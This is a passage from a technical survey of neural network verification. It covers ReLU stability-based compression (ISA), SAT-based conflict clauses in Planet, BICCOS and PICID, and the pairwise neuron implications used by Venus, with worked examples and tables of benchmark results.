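LEO solves up to two MILPs per neuron, which becomes slow as networks grow. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with a single MILP. The method relies on stability being much easier to refute than to prove. One input where a neuron is active and another where it is inactive are enough to show that the neuron is unstable, and the same two inputs may show this for many neurons at once.

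The ISA algorithm keeps a list of phases that no known input has produced. It first runs the training images through the network and crosses off every phase that occurs. It then uses a MILP to find an input in D that produces as many of the remaining phases as possible, crosses those off, and continues the search within the same solver run. When the solver proves that the maximum is zero, no input in D produces any phase still on the list, so the neurons with those phases are stable.

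In the small network, without e and with 0.1 added to c and d, all four neurons are active at x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 1. At x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = −1, a and b are inactive, while c and d are both 0.1. So a and b are unstable, and the only phases left on the list are "c inactive" and "d inactive". A single proof that no input produces either phase shows that c and d are active on every input.

A MILP solver spends much of its time looking for solutions that satisfy all the constraints. For this problem they are easy to find, because running the network on any input gives one. ISA runs the network on the inputs that appear in the solver's relaxed linear programs. The median speedup over LEO's method was 83-fold on MNIST and 183-fold on CIFAR-10. The worst-case running time is still exponential, because the one remaining problem is NP-hard.

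A revised version of LEO then performs all the deletions and merges of a layer in one step. Serra and colleagues trained five networks per setting and gave ISA three hours for each. The rows below show some of their results. "4×100" means four hidden layers of 100 neurons, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Data and network | ℓ1 constant | Accuracy (without ℓ1) | Neurons removed | Connections removed | Mean time | Timeouts |
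|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×100 | 0.0002 | 97.91% (97.92%) | 18% | 31% | 3.5 s | 0 of 5 |
| MNIST 2×400 | 0.000125 | 98.05% (98.1%) | 18% | 32% | 50 s | 0 of 5 |
| MNIST 4×100 | 0.0002 | 98.09% (97.93%) | 17% | 30% | 1,000 s | 1 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 2×100 | 0.00005 | 53.6% (54.3%) | 31% | 56% | 13 s | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 5×100 | 0.00005 | 54% (53%) | 13% | 16% | 30 s | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10 2×400 | 0.0002 | 50.3% (58.7%) | 58% | 83% | 45 s | 0 of 5 |
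| CIFAR-100 2×400 | 0.00005 | 30.2% (30.2%) | 27% | 42% | 60 s | 1 of 5 |
| CIFAR-100 5×100 | 0.00005 | 25.4% (24.2%) | 13% | 13% | 40 s | 3 of 5 |

Without regularisation, the share removed was again zero for all these classifiers. The means exclude runs that timed out, so the last row describes only two networks. The paper's headline claim is that up to 56% of connections can be removed on CIFAR-10 without worsening accuracy, but in the tables the 56% figure is for the 2×100 networks, whose accuracy was 0.7 points lower than without regularisation.

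The most extreme results came from autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their own input. With hidden layers of 100, 10 and 100 neurons and an ℓ1 constant of 0.0002, the algorithm removed 95% of the neurons in under three seconds. For each architecture, three or four of the five networks trained with this constant had only stable hidden layers, so whole layers could be merged on the full domain, an outcome not expected in the 2020 paper. But regularisation this strong had already reduced these networks to a linear function followed by the output layer's ReLUs, and their loss was 0.077, against 0.045 without regularisation.

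The method also finds connections that ordinary pruning misses. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, doesn't guarantee that the network's output stays the same, and it usually requires retraining. When Serra and colleagues ran it at the same pruning ratio as their own method, it kept 18% of the connections that theirs had removed. Magnitude pruning would have kept some of these until it had deleted 99% of all connections, although deleting them doesn't change the network's output.

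### From proven to approximate removal

Proving stability limits the size of network the method can handle, so Serra and colleagues also tried treating neurons as stable if they kept one phase on all the training images. On average, this selected 32% of the neurons in MNIST classifiers and 41% in CIFAR-10 classifiers. About 1% of the selected neurons changed phase on the test images. This approach takes little compute and is nearly right on typical images, but the resulting network is no longer equivalent to the original on D, so a property proven for it may fail for the original.

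Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, go further by merging layers through neurons that are almost always active. They report lossless compression to a quarter of the original size in most of the models they tested. This figure doesn't update the proven shares, because an almost-always-active neuron is not stable in the sense used here, and some authors call compression lossless when only the accuracy is unchanged.

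Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, embed small trained networks in optimisation problems from chemical engineering. To make these problems easier to solve, they also remove some unstable neurons, so the reduced network is only approximate. Their method shifts the constants of neurons that are almost always inactive until they are stable, deletes them, merges neurons with similar activation patterns, and finally stabilises those that are almost always active. On their largest problem, this cut solving time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions stayed within 1% of the reference. A 1% error can be acceptable in engineering, but a verifier whose results must hold for the original network would need a proven bound on the error.

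### Why a small region fixes more neurons

Suppose a query lets each pixel of a photograph change by at most r, and let p₀ be a first-layer neuron's pre-activation on the original photograph. The pre-activation then stays between p₀ − r(P + N) and p₀ + r(P + N), where P + N is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights, so the neuron is stable whenever |p₀| ≥ r(P + N). The whole domain is the same kind of box, centred on a uniformly grey image with r = 0.5. At r = 0.1, the pre-activation at the centre therefore needs to be only a fifth as far from zero as it does for the whole domain.

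A neuron with P = N = 20 and β = −1 has a pre-activation that ranges from −21 to 19 over the whole domain, so it is unstable. Within r = 0.1 of a photograph where the pre-activation is −6, it ranges from −10 to −2, so the neuron is inactive. The effect of restricting the domain grows with depth, because a fixed inactive neuron outputs exactly 0 and a fixed active one outputs a narrow range, which tightens the bounds of the next layer.

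The original small network behaves in the same way. If we restrict x₁ to [0.1, 0.2] and x₂ to [0.5, 0.6], a lies in [0.6, 0.8] and b in [0.3, 0.5]. Plain interval arithmetic is then enough to show that c and d are also active, so all four ReLUs are fixed.

Serra and colleagues tried a milder restriction on MNIST. They required the sum of all pixels to lie between 15 and 320, the range they observed in the data, instead of the full range of 0 to 784. This reduced the mean running time by 17.7% among the runs that finished in time. They did not report how many more neurons became stable.

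A neuron that is stable on D is also stable on every region inside D, so the shares in the tables are lower bounds on what a verifier could remove from the same network for a local query. For networks trained without regularisation, this is only the trivial bound of zero. A reduction like that of Zhong and colleagues, computed for one query's input set, can remove more, but the verifier has to build a new one for each query.

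## Planet and its successors: phases as variables of a SAT solver

When Reluplex backtracks out of a split, it restores the old bounds and loses every phase it deduced under that split. It has to repeat the deduction if the same situation comes up elsewhere in the search. Planet, a verifier that Ehlers published in the same year, uses a SAT solver to choose phases and can store such deductions as clauses, which hold everywhere in the search.

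A SAT solver extends a partial assignment by unit propagation, which makes the last statement in a clause true when all the others are false. When every statement in a clause is false, the solver has reached a conflict and backtracks. Planet's initial clauses require only that each ReLU has exactly one phase, so unit propagation can deduce nothing about the network. During the search, Planet adds information about the network using bound propagation and a linear relaxation.

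### The relaxation and the main loop

Planet's relaxation is the relaxed MILP encoding with the 0/1 variable δ eliminated, which merges the two upper limits on an unstable ReLU's output into the single limit z ≤ u(p − l)/(u − l). Before the search, Planet adds the negated property to the relaxation, then minimizes and maximizes every neuron's value. The new bounds give a tighter relaxation, so Planet repeats the process until the bounds barely change.

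On the small network, with the property that y stays below 4.5, this phase is already enough. The relaxation allows y to reach at most about 4.19, so Planet would return UNSAT without searching. On harder queries it enters a loop:

1. The SAT solver performs unit propagation and resolves any conflicts.
2. Planet propagates bounds through the network under the phases chosen so far. If they force another phase, it returns this to the SAT solver as a clause and goes back to step 1.
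3. When no more phases follow, a linear programming solver checks whether the relaxation still has a solution under the chosen phases.
4. If it has none, Planet adds a conflict clause and goes back to step 1.
5. If it has one and every phase is chosen, the answer is SAT. Otherwise the SAT solver picks a phase for another ReLU.

Each chosen phase replaces one neuron's relaxation with an exact linear equation, so the next check is stricter. Bound propagation (step 2) runs before the linear program (step 3) because its running time is linear in the size of the network, far less than the time needed to solve the linear program.

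To follow these steps on the small network, we ignore the property and suppose that the SAT solver makes b active. As we have seen, a is then at least 0.2 and so active, which Planet can find by propagating bounds backwards from b to x₂ and then forwards to a. The same interval reasoning doesn't fix the phase of c, because with A in [0.2, 2] and B in [0, 0.9] it only shows that c is at least −0.7. The relaxation implies that c = 2x₁, but Planet uses it to test the phases already chosen, so the phase of c stays open until the SAT solver tries making c inactive and the linear program has no solution.

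Planet also gets clauses from linear programs that have a solution. In step 3 it minimizes the total output of the ReLUs without a phase. In a network with only ReLUs, a minimum above zero means that at least one of these ReLUs must be active, and Planet adds this as a clause. Planet also caches the ReLUs whose values in the solution satisfy the ReLU function exactly. If the SAT solver later picks the phases those values indicate, Planet can skip the linear program.

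### Conflict clauses

The simplest conflict clause rules out the exact combination of phases that failed. In the example, that combination was "a active", "b active" and "c inactive", so the clause would be "a is inactive, or b is inactive, or c is active". But the phase of a did not contribute to the failure, and a clause without it would rule out more combinations.

Ehlers uses elastic filtering to find the phases that cause a conflict. He adds a slack variable to the constraints of each chosen phase, so that the solution may violate them by that amount, and minimizes the total slack. In the example, the total is 0.2, and the slack for a is zero. Suppose the solver assigns the 0.2 to b. Planet fixes that slack at zero and solves again, and the slack for c becomes 0.2. With both slacks fixed at zero, the program has no solution, so the phases of b and c are enough to cause the conflict.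 The resulting clause is "b is inactive or c is active".

This method solves a series of linear programs for each conflict. Ehlers accepted the extra computation because the resulting clauses were much shorter. He considered a faster method that SMT solvers commonly use, but judged it less suitable here because the relaxation contains so many constraints that don't depend on any phase.

### A clause with two phases is an implication

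Bound propagation in the example showed that "b active and a inactive" is impossible. As a clause, this is "b is inactive or a is active", which means that an active b forces a to be active and an inactive a forces b to be inactive. Let r be a neuron's 0/1 phase variable, written δ earlier, with 1 for active. The implication is then the inequality

r_b ≤ r_a.

Likewise, the conflict clause becomes r_b ≤ r_c. An inactive b also forces c to be active, which gives r_b + r_c ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 2r_c ≥ 1. Since r_c is 0 or 1, the two clauses fix c as active, as testing both phases of b did.

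Longer clauses work in the same way. Suppose a branch assumes that the ReLUs in a set Z⁺ are active and those in a set Z⁻ are inactive, and the verifier refutes it. Any remaining solution must differ from the branch in at least one phase, so

Σ r_i over Z⁺ − Σ r_i over Z⁻ ≤ |Z⁺| − 1,

where |Z⁺| is the number of ReLUs in Z⁺. With Z⁺ = {b} and Z⁻ = {a}, this is r_b − r_a ≤ 0, the implication above. With a single ReLU, the inequality fixes its phase.

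The solver can refute a branch either because no input produces its phases or because every input that produces them satisfies the property. With the property y < 4.5, the solver refutes the branch where b is inactive because y is at most 4 there, and it learns "b is active". Like Reluplex's deductions from y ≥ 4.5, this is guaranteed only for inputs that violate the property, but the implication r_b ≤ r_a holds for every allowed input, whatever the property.

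The verifier also has to enter a branch and refute it before it can learn each conflict clause. Venus, the subject of the next section, derives implications between pairs of neurons without waiting for a branch to fail. Planet's bound propagation doesn't need a failed branch either, but it finds only what follows from the phases that the search has just chosen.

### Planet's experiments

Ehlers tested Planet on two networks that contain max-pooling neurons, which output the largest of their inputs. Planet gives each max-pooling neuron one Boolean variable per input. The first network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It has 19 ReLUs in its last hidden layer and two at the output. Ehlers generated 500 queries by searching for the largest change to the inputs that leaves the prediction the same.

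The SMT solver Yices and the MILP solver Gurobi were both too slow for practical use on their own. When Ehlers gave them Planet's linear relaxation as extra constraints, both improved greatly, and Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. The relaxation therefore accounts for much of the gain, and the experiment doesn't isolate what the clauses contribute. Gurobi is also a highly optimized commercial product, while Planet spent most of its time solving linear programs with a slower open-source solver.

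The second network classifies handwritten digits with 95.05% accuracy. It has 48 max-pooling neurons with 16 inputs each and 18 ReLUs, so there are 2²¹⁰ phase combinations (the paper gives 2¹⁶², apparently a slip). Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that a certain image of a 3 can't be classified as a 4 if each pixel changes by at most 8% of the intensity range and the pixels near the border stay fixed. At 12% it timed out after four hours. Its output showed that it was learning long conflict clauses, which help little because each excludes few combinations. Ehlers took them as a sign of a difficult query.

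These tests involve so few ReLUs that we can learn little from them about phase deduction in larger ReLU networks. Ehlers reports running times but not how many phases the solver deduced or how many clauses it learned.

### BICCOS: clauses as cuts

A SAT solver can use a clause only after the search has settled all but one of its phases. Written as an inequality, the clause can help earlier, because the relaxation lets r_b and r_a take values between 0 and 1. For example, r_b ≤ r_a excludes the point r_b = 0.5, r_a = 0.2 even if neither neuron has been split. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) uses such inequalities in BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN. Each time branch and bound refutes a subproblem, BICCOS can turn the splits that led there into such an inequality and add it as a cut to all the open subproblems.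 An earlier method in α,β-CROWN took its cuts from a MILP solver, which often finds none in time on large networks.

Adding a cut unchanged doesn't help the search tree that produced it. Suppose the search splits on neuron 1 and then on neuron 3, and refutes the case where both are inactive. The cut is r₁ + r₃ ≥ 1. In every other subproblem of that tree, at least one of the two neurons is active, so the cut already holds. A cut can only help if it involves fewer neurons than the path it came from, or if another search tree uses it.

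BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut. It scores each split by how much it improved the bound, drops low-scoring splits that had no weight in the final bound, and checks whether the remaining ones still refute the subproblem. On the small network, shortening would replace r_a + r_b − r_c ≤ 1 with r_b ≤ r_c. The values r_a = r_b = 0.5 and r_c = 0 satisfy the long inequality but not the short one.

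BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees with different splits before the main search, since a cut from one tree can add new information to another. The main search then explores its tree level by level, because subproblems near the root have fewer splits and give shorter cuts.

Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with two versions of α,β-CROWN, one without cuts (β-CROWN) and one with the MILP solver's cuts. The table shows how many queries each method verified, and its last column gives the upper bound on how many any verifier could prove.

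| Benchmark | β-CROWN | MILP solver's cuts | BICCOS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| cifar100-tinyimagenet-2022 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The gains are small but consistent, and they extend to networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, where the MILP solver supplied no cuts. The effect on the search tree varied much more. On one CIFAR-10 network, the basic version of BICCOS found an average of 169 cuts per query and reduced the average number of subproblems from 63,810 to 18,614. On tinyimagenet-2024 the average fell only from 907 to 903. On another CIFAR-10 network it rose from 1,566 to 26,609, although BICCOS verified 55% of the images, compared with 51% without cuts. The additional images may explain part of the rise if they were harder to verify. The comparison does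 not include the number of ReLUs that the cuts fixed.

### PICID: reading the clause off a proof

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. It produces proofs so that an independent program can check its verification results, and it derives its conflict clauses from the same proofs. PICID finds the phases responsible for a conflict in the proof of that conflict, whereas Planet solves extra linear programs to find them. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) had already suggested using Marabou's proofs this way.

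The proof is a Farkas certificate, a list of one weight per equation in the linear program. Every equation has the form "sum = 0", so any weighted total of these sums must also equal 0. If the variables' bounds imply that the total is negative, no solution exists. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such weights exist whenever the linear program has no solution, and the simplex method can produce them as it runs.

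For each ReLU, PICID keeps Marabou's extra variable s, equal to the output minus the pre-activation. In the conflict between "b active" and "c inactive", for example, the split on b sets the upper bound of s_b to 0, and the split on c sets the upper bound of C to 0.

| Equation | Weight |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − a = 0 | −1 |
| x₂ − x₁ − b = 0 | 1 |
| A − B − c = 0 | −1 |
| A − a − s_a = 0 | 1 |
| B − b − s_b = 0 | −1 |
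| C − c − s_c = 0 | 1 |

The weighted total is

C + s_b − s_a − s_c − 2x₁ = 0.

But C and s_b are at most 0, s_a and s_c are at least 0, and x₁ is at least 0.1, so the left side is at most −0.2, which is a contradiction. Of the five bounds used, the lower bounds of s_a, s_c and x₁ hold throughout the query, and the other two came from the splits on b and c. Splitting a as active too would have set the upper bound of s_a, which the proof doesn't use. The clause is therefore "b is inactive or c is active", the one that elastic filtering found.

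In larger proofs, some bounds are deduced from earlier ones. PICID traces each deduced bound back through its certificate until it reaches only splits and the query's original bounds. Along the way, it discards deductions that the proof doesn't need, using a procedure adapted from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025). PICID uses the same tracing to give the SAT solver the reason a set of splits forced a particular phase.

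Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format. The table shows how many queries each solved within 90 minutes (ACAS Xu and MNIST) or 30 minutes (the others).

| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou with proofs | PICID | PICID, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 122 | 137 | 155 |
| Cersyve (control) | 20 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| SafeNLP (text) | 1,080 | 780 | 866 | 895 |
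| MNIST, fully connected | 540 | 201 | 234 | 269 |

On UNSAT queries that all methods solved, single-core PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster than Marabou. This speedup can't be attributed to learned clauses alone, since PICID also changes how the solver chooses its splits. Results on SAT queries were mixed, and on MNIST PICID found 25 violating inputs while Marabou found 36. NeuralSAT solved all 180 ACAS Xu queries, and did so faster than PICID, because it uses bounding methods for which PICID can't yet produce proofs. However, the checker confirmed only 58 of NeuralSAT's proofs, compared with 94 of single-core PICID's.

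PICID gave one wrong answer, returning UNSAT on a query for which Marabou found a violating input. It couldn't justify one step of its proof, and that gap showed where the error might lie.

### Reusing clauses in later queries

Verifiers often answer many similar queries about one network. For instance, a program tries one radius after another to find the largest within which no change to an image alters its class. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses conflict clauses from earlier queries in later ones.

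This is sound if the new query refines the old one, meaning that its input set and its set of violating outputs both lie inside the old ones. Every counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one, so a combination of phases that the verifier has refuted stays refuted. Without refinement, a learned clause can fail. In the small network, the clause "b is active", learned for y < 4.5, fails for y < 3.5, because at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.9 the output is 3.8 and b is inactive. Even r_b ≤ r_a fails if we widen the range of x₁ to include −0.6, because b is active and a is inactive at x₁ = −0.6, x₂ = 0. In a search over radii, each query can therefore reuse clauses only from queries with a larger radius.

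Elsaleh and colleagues built this into Marabou, again using CaDiCaL. After Marabou propagates bounds at a node of the search tree, the SAT solver checks the current phases against the stored clauses. It either refutes the node or returns any further phases that follow. The table shows averages per task, and "uses" counts the nodes pruned and the phases fixed by inherited clauses.

| Task | Time without reuse | Time with reuse | Clauses recorded | Uses |
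|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, MNIST | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Splitting the input set, spacecraft docking | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explaining traffic-sign predictions | fixed time budget | fixed time budget | 92.1 | 2.3 |

Reuse also raised the number of MNIST images with a completed radius from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The third task is to find a small set of pixels that is enough to determine the predicted class. Reuse reduced the average size of this set only from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, and only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse.

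Inherited clauses rarely had an effect. For spacecraft docking, they were used fewer than two times per task, yet the running time nearly halved, possibly because a clause that prunes a node near the root saves searching the whole subtree below it. Shorter clauses could probably prune more. Elsaleh and colleagues record every split on the path to a refuted node, including those that played no part in refuting it, and leave shortening the clauses to future work.

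## Venus: deriving implications between two neurons

Botoeva and colleagues compute implications between pairs of neurons from the network's weights and bounds, rather than learning them from failed branches. Their verifier, Venus, encodes the query as a MILP and solves it with Gurobi. While Gurobi searches, Venus looks for implications between unstable ReLUs and adds them to the MILP as cuts.

### Four types of implication

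Botoeva and colleagues define the dependency relation of a network as the set of pairs (i, j) of unstable neurons for which j becomes stable whenever i does. Read literally, this would require both phases of i to fix j, but their lemmas need only one. Two of the same researchers, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, give a clearer definition in the successor paper, *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021). A given phase of j depends on a given phase of i if every allowed input that puts i in its given phase also puts j in its given phase.

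Each neuron has two phases, so the phases of i and j can combine in four ways. There are four types of implication, and each rules out one of these combinations. In the table, i and j stand for the neurons' pre-activations and rᵢ and rⱼ for their 0/1 phase variables. The last two columns give the test for neurons in the same layer, which the next part explains.

| Implication | Rules out | As an inequality | i wherever j = 0 | j wherever i = 0 |
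|---|---|---|---|---|
| i active → j inactive | both active | rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ 1 | negative | negative |
| i inactive → j active | both inactive | rᵢ + rⱼ ≥ 1 | positive | positive |
| i active → j active | i active, j inactive | rᵢ ≤ rⱼ | negative | positive |
| i inactive → j inactive | i inactive, j active | rⱼ ≤ rᵢ | positive | negative |

A pair of neurons can belong to two of the four types, although Botoeva and colleagues describe the types as disjoint sets of pairs. For example, if j is always twice i, then j is active whenever i is active and inactive whenever i is inactive.

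Davis and Wu treat an implication as an unordered pair of incompatible phases, so a single inequality covers both the implication and its contrapositive, as with Planet's two-phase clauses.

### Two neurons in the same layer

Two neurons i and j in the same layer compute weighted sums of the same values, so Lemma 1 of the Venus paper can test them for an implication using two pairs of bounds. The verifier computes lower and upper bounds on i's sum over the inputs where j's sum is exactly 0, and on j's sum over the inputs where i's sum is exactly 0. If the signs of these bounds match a row of the table, that row's implication holds.

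In the running network, take neuron i to be b = x₂ − x₁ and neuron j to be a = x₁ + x₂. When a = 0, x₂ = −x₁, so b = −2x₁, which is between −2 and −0.2. When b = 0, x₂ = x₁, so a = 2x₁, which is between 0.2 and 2. The first value is negative and the second is positive, as in the third row, so a is active whenever b is.

To see why two slices are enough, suppose the implication failed. There would then be an input P with b ≥ 0 and a < 0. Since a is unstable, there is also an input Q with a > 0. Now move from P to Q in a straight line, which stays inside the input set because the set is a box:

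1. Along the line, a rises continuously from a negative to a positive value. Let R be the first point where a = 0.
2. At R, b is negative, because b is negative wherever a = 0.
3. So b falls from at least 0 at P to below 0 at R, and it must equal 0 at some point before R.
4. At that point a is still negative. But a is positive wherever b = 0, which is a contradiction.

The same argument, with the signs changed, proves the other three rows. Geometrically, the lines a = 0 and b = 0 in the plane of x₁ and x₂ meet only at the origin, which is outside the input box. They therefore cut the box into three regions instead of four, and no region has b active and a inactive.

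In Botoeva and colleagues' original network, x₁ ranges from 0 to 1, so the box includes the origin. The implication still holds, but Lemma 1 doesn't detect it because the lemma requires strict signs and both slices contain a point where a = b = 0. The lemma's "if and only if" therefore fails in this borderline case. Replacing < with ≤ and > with ≥ would recover the implication but would be unsafe in general. If b = −a, each neuron is exactly 0 on the other's slice, so all four relaxed tests succeed, even though b is active wherever a is negative.

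Planet's bound propagation found the same implication, but Lemma 1 can also find implications that plain interval propagation misses. Let a′ = x₁ + x₂ and b′ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Then b′ can't be active unless a′ is. But if we assume b′ ≥ 0, interval propagation only gives a lower bound of −0.5 for each input, which allows a′ to be as low as −1. Lemma 1 proves the implication because b′ = −0.5 on the slice a′ = 0 and a′ = 0.5 on the slice b′ = 0.

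When the verifier eliminates a variable to compute the slice bounds, it has to keep that variable's bounds, or the test can fail. For example, to bound b where a = 0, we could eliminate x₁ instead of x₂, which gives b = 2x₂. Interval arithmetic with x₂ in [−1, 1] then puts b in [−2, 2], and the test fails. It succeeds if we also require x₁ = −x₂ to be at least 0.1, which limits x₂ to [−1, −0.1].

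In deeper layers, the shared values are the previous layer's outputs. The test lets each output vary independently within its bounds. The resulting set of combinations includes every one the network can produce, so any implication the test finds is valid. The set also includes combinations the network cannot produce, so the test can miss some implications.

### Two neurons in adjacent layers

If i is in one layer and j in the next, j receives i's output multiplied by a weight w. Let uᵢ be the upper bound of i, and let Lⱼ and Uⱼ be the interval bounds of j. An inactive i contributes exactly 0 to j, so the verifier can find the new bounds by taking i's worst-case contribution out of the old ones. This is Lemma 3:

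- i inactive forces j inactive if and only if Uⱼ − w·uᵢ ≤ 0.
- i inactive forces j active if and only if Lⱼ − w·uᵢ ≥ 0.
- i active never forces j into either phase.

The upper bound can fall this way only if w is positive, and the lower bound can rise only if w is negative. Fixing i as active yields no implication because its output can still lie anywhere from 0 to uᵢ, the range already used in interval arithmetic.

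In c = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), the weight from b to c is −1. The upper bound of b is 0.9 and the lower bound of c is −0.9. If b is inactive, the lower bound of c rises to −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, so c must be active.

Botoeva and colleagues use this pair as an example, with slightly wider bounds. Their figure caption incorrectly states that an inactive b forces c to be inactive. In the text, they compute that c lies between 0 and 2 when b is inactive, and correctly conclude that c is active.

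The two implications reduce the eight phase patterns of a, b and c as follows.

| a | b | c | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | active | active | b active → a active |
| inactive | active | inactive | b active → a active |
| inactive | inactive | inactive | b inactive → c active |
| active | inactive | inactive | b inactive → c active |
| inactive | inactive | active | – |
| active | inactive | active | – |
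| active | active | active | – |
| active | active | inactive | – |

The same-layer implication leaves six patterns, and the adjacent-layer implication reduces these to four. The last pattern in the table can't occur either, since c is active on every input, but this doesn't follow from either lemma.

Lemma 3 as printed also yields a third implication here, but adding it would be a mistake. The upper bound of c is 2, and a contributes at most 2 of it. Since 2 − 2 ≤ 0, the lemma implies that c is inactive whenever a is. When a and b are both inactive, c is exactly 0, so either phase is correct. But the cut from b then requires c to be active, and the cut from a requires it to be inactive. Together they exclude every input for which a and b are inactive, such as x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = −1. If the only violating inputs were among these, the verifier would wrongly report the property as proven.

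Assigning zero consistently to one phase fixes this. If zero counts as active, the test for "inactive" must be strict, and the implication from a disappears. Kouvaros and Lomuscio define active as at least 0 and inactive as below 0. In a trained network with non-zero constants, a pre-activation will almost never be exactly 0 over a whole region, but in a network without constants it is exactly 0 whenever all the neurons feeding it are inactive.

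### What an implication is worth

Each implication rules out a quarter of the 2ⁿ activation patterns of n unstable ReLUs. The number of patterns that several implications rule out together depends on which neurons and phases they involve.

Twenty unstable neurons have 1,048,576 possible activation patterns. If ten implications each apply to a separate pair, each pair has three possible combinations instead of four. This leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 patterns, or about 5.6% of the total.

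Now suppose that the 20 neurons form a chain, in which each neuron, when active, forces the next one to be active. A pattern is then determined by its first active neuron, since all later ones must also be active. This gives 20 patterns, plus the one with no active neuron, for a total of 21. The chain has 19 implications. If 19 implications instead all start from neuron 1, so that its being active forces every other neuron to be active, they leave 2¹⁹ + 1 patterns, slightly more than half of the 2²⁰ possible without implications.

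These figures count patterns, most of which branch and bound never visits. An implication saves work only where the search would otherwise split. In the first section's search on the running network, the implication from b to a would save one of the four subproblems, because the search would not have to split on a when b is active. The implication from b to c would save nothing, because the search settled the half with b inactive without splitting on c.

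### When the adjacent-layer test is exact

The "if and only if" in Lemma 3 holds for interval bounds, but a real network can have implications between adjacent layers that the lemma excludes. For example, subtracting 0.1 from the running network's neuron d gives d′ = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) − 0.1, with interval bounds [−0.1, 2.8]. If b is active, then a is too, so d′ = 2x₂ − 0.1. An active b also requires x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 0.1, so d′ is at least 0.1. An active b therefore forces d′ to be active, although Lemma 3 rules out any implication from an active neuron to the next layer.

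The lemma also misses some implications from inactive neurons. If a is inactive, b is inactive as well, so d′ = −0.1 and is inactive. Lemma 3 only lowers the upper bound to 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, because it removes a's contribution but doesn't account for b's contribution also becoming zero.

Missed implications only slow a verifier down, but false ones make it wrong. Lemma 3 can produce false implications if Lⱼ or Uⱼ comes from a tighter method than interval arithmetic. For example, let c′ = c − 0.1, whose exact lower bound is −0.1. Removing b's contribution from this bound gives −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the lemma would falsely conclude that c′ is active whenever b is inactive. At x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = −1, both a and b are inactive, and c′ is −0.1. The error arises because the exact bound did not include b's worst-case contribution, so we can't subtract it. With the interval bound of c′, which is −1, the test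 correctly fails because −1 + 0.9 is negative.

This matters because Venus also uses symbolic interval propagation, a form of linear bound propagation, and Botoeva and colleagues point out that tighter bounds lead to more implications. A verifier can safely benefit from tighter bounds by using them for the previous layer's outputs, then computing Lⱼ and Uⱼ from those bounds with one step of interval arithmetic.

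### Implications that skip a layer

The Venus paper considers only adjacent layers because its Lemma 2 states that any pattern satisfying all implications between adjacent layers also satisfies those between layers further apart. A neuron can influence a later layer only through the layers in between, which makes the lemma plausible. But layers pass on values, and a neuron's range can shrink a lot without its phase becoming fixed.

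A small network shows this. Let x₁ lie in [−9, 9] and x₂ in [−1, 1], and write capital letters for outputs, as before.

| Layer | Neuron | Pre-activation | Interval bounds | Bounds if p is inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | x₁ | [−9, 9] | at most 0 |
| 1 | s | x₂ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| 2 | q | P + S − 1 | [−1, 10] | [−1, 1] |
| 3 | t | Q − 5 | [−5, 5] | [−5, −4] |

Neuron s is always active, and the other three are unstable. If p is inactive, t is inactive. But neither phase of p fixes the phase of q, since q = x₂ when p is inactive and q = x₁ + x₂ when p is active, and both can have either sign. The only implication between adjacent layers is that t is inactive if q is inactive, because Q = 0 gives t = −5.

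The pattern with p inactive and q and t active satisfies the adjacent-layer implication, but no input produces it. Lemma 2 is therefore false even with exact bounds, since every step of the argument holds for the exact network. The adjacent-layer implication allows six of the eight patterns of p, q and t, but the network can produce only five.

Recomputing the bounds during the search makes up for much of this. When the search makes p inactive, interval arithmetic puts t between −5 and −4, as in the last column, so t is fixed without any implication from p. But this only works if the search fixes p first. If it makes t active first, forward propagation gives no new information about p, although an active t forces p to be active. MILP-based verifiers often split on early layers first, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio note, which makes this order less common.

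Propagating bounds backwards gives the remaining implication in this example, that p is active if t is. If t is active, Q is at least 5, so q is at least 5. Since S is at most 2, P must be at least 4, and p is active. Planet's bound propagation can do this. In an example from Ehlers, two ReLUs feed a max-pooling neuron whose output must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If one ReLU is inactive, the other has to be active, or the output would be 0. Lemma 1 doesn't give this implication between two neurons of the same layer, because it comes from a requirement on a later layer.

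### Why Venus searches for implications during the search

General-purpose MILP solvers already look for implications between 0/1 variables before the search begins, using a technique called probing. As *Enhancing Presolve in Mixed Integer Programming by Combining Probing and Dual Fixing* (2026) describes it, the solver sets a variable to 0 and then to 1, propagates the bounds each time, and records which other variables become fixed. If one of the two values is impossible, it fixes the variable at the other. According to the paper, every leading MILP solver includes probing.

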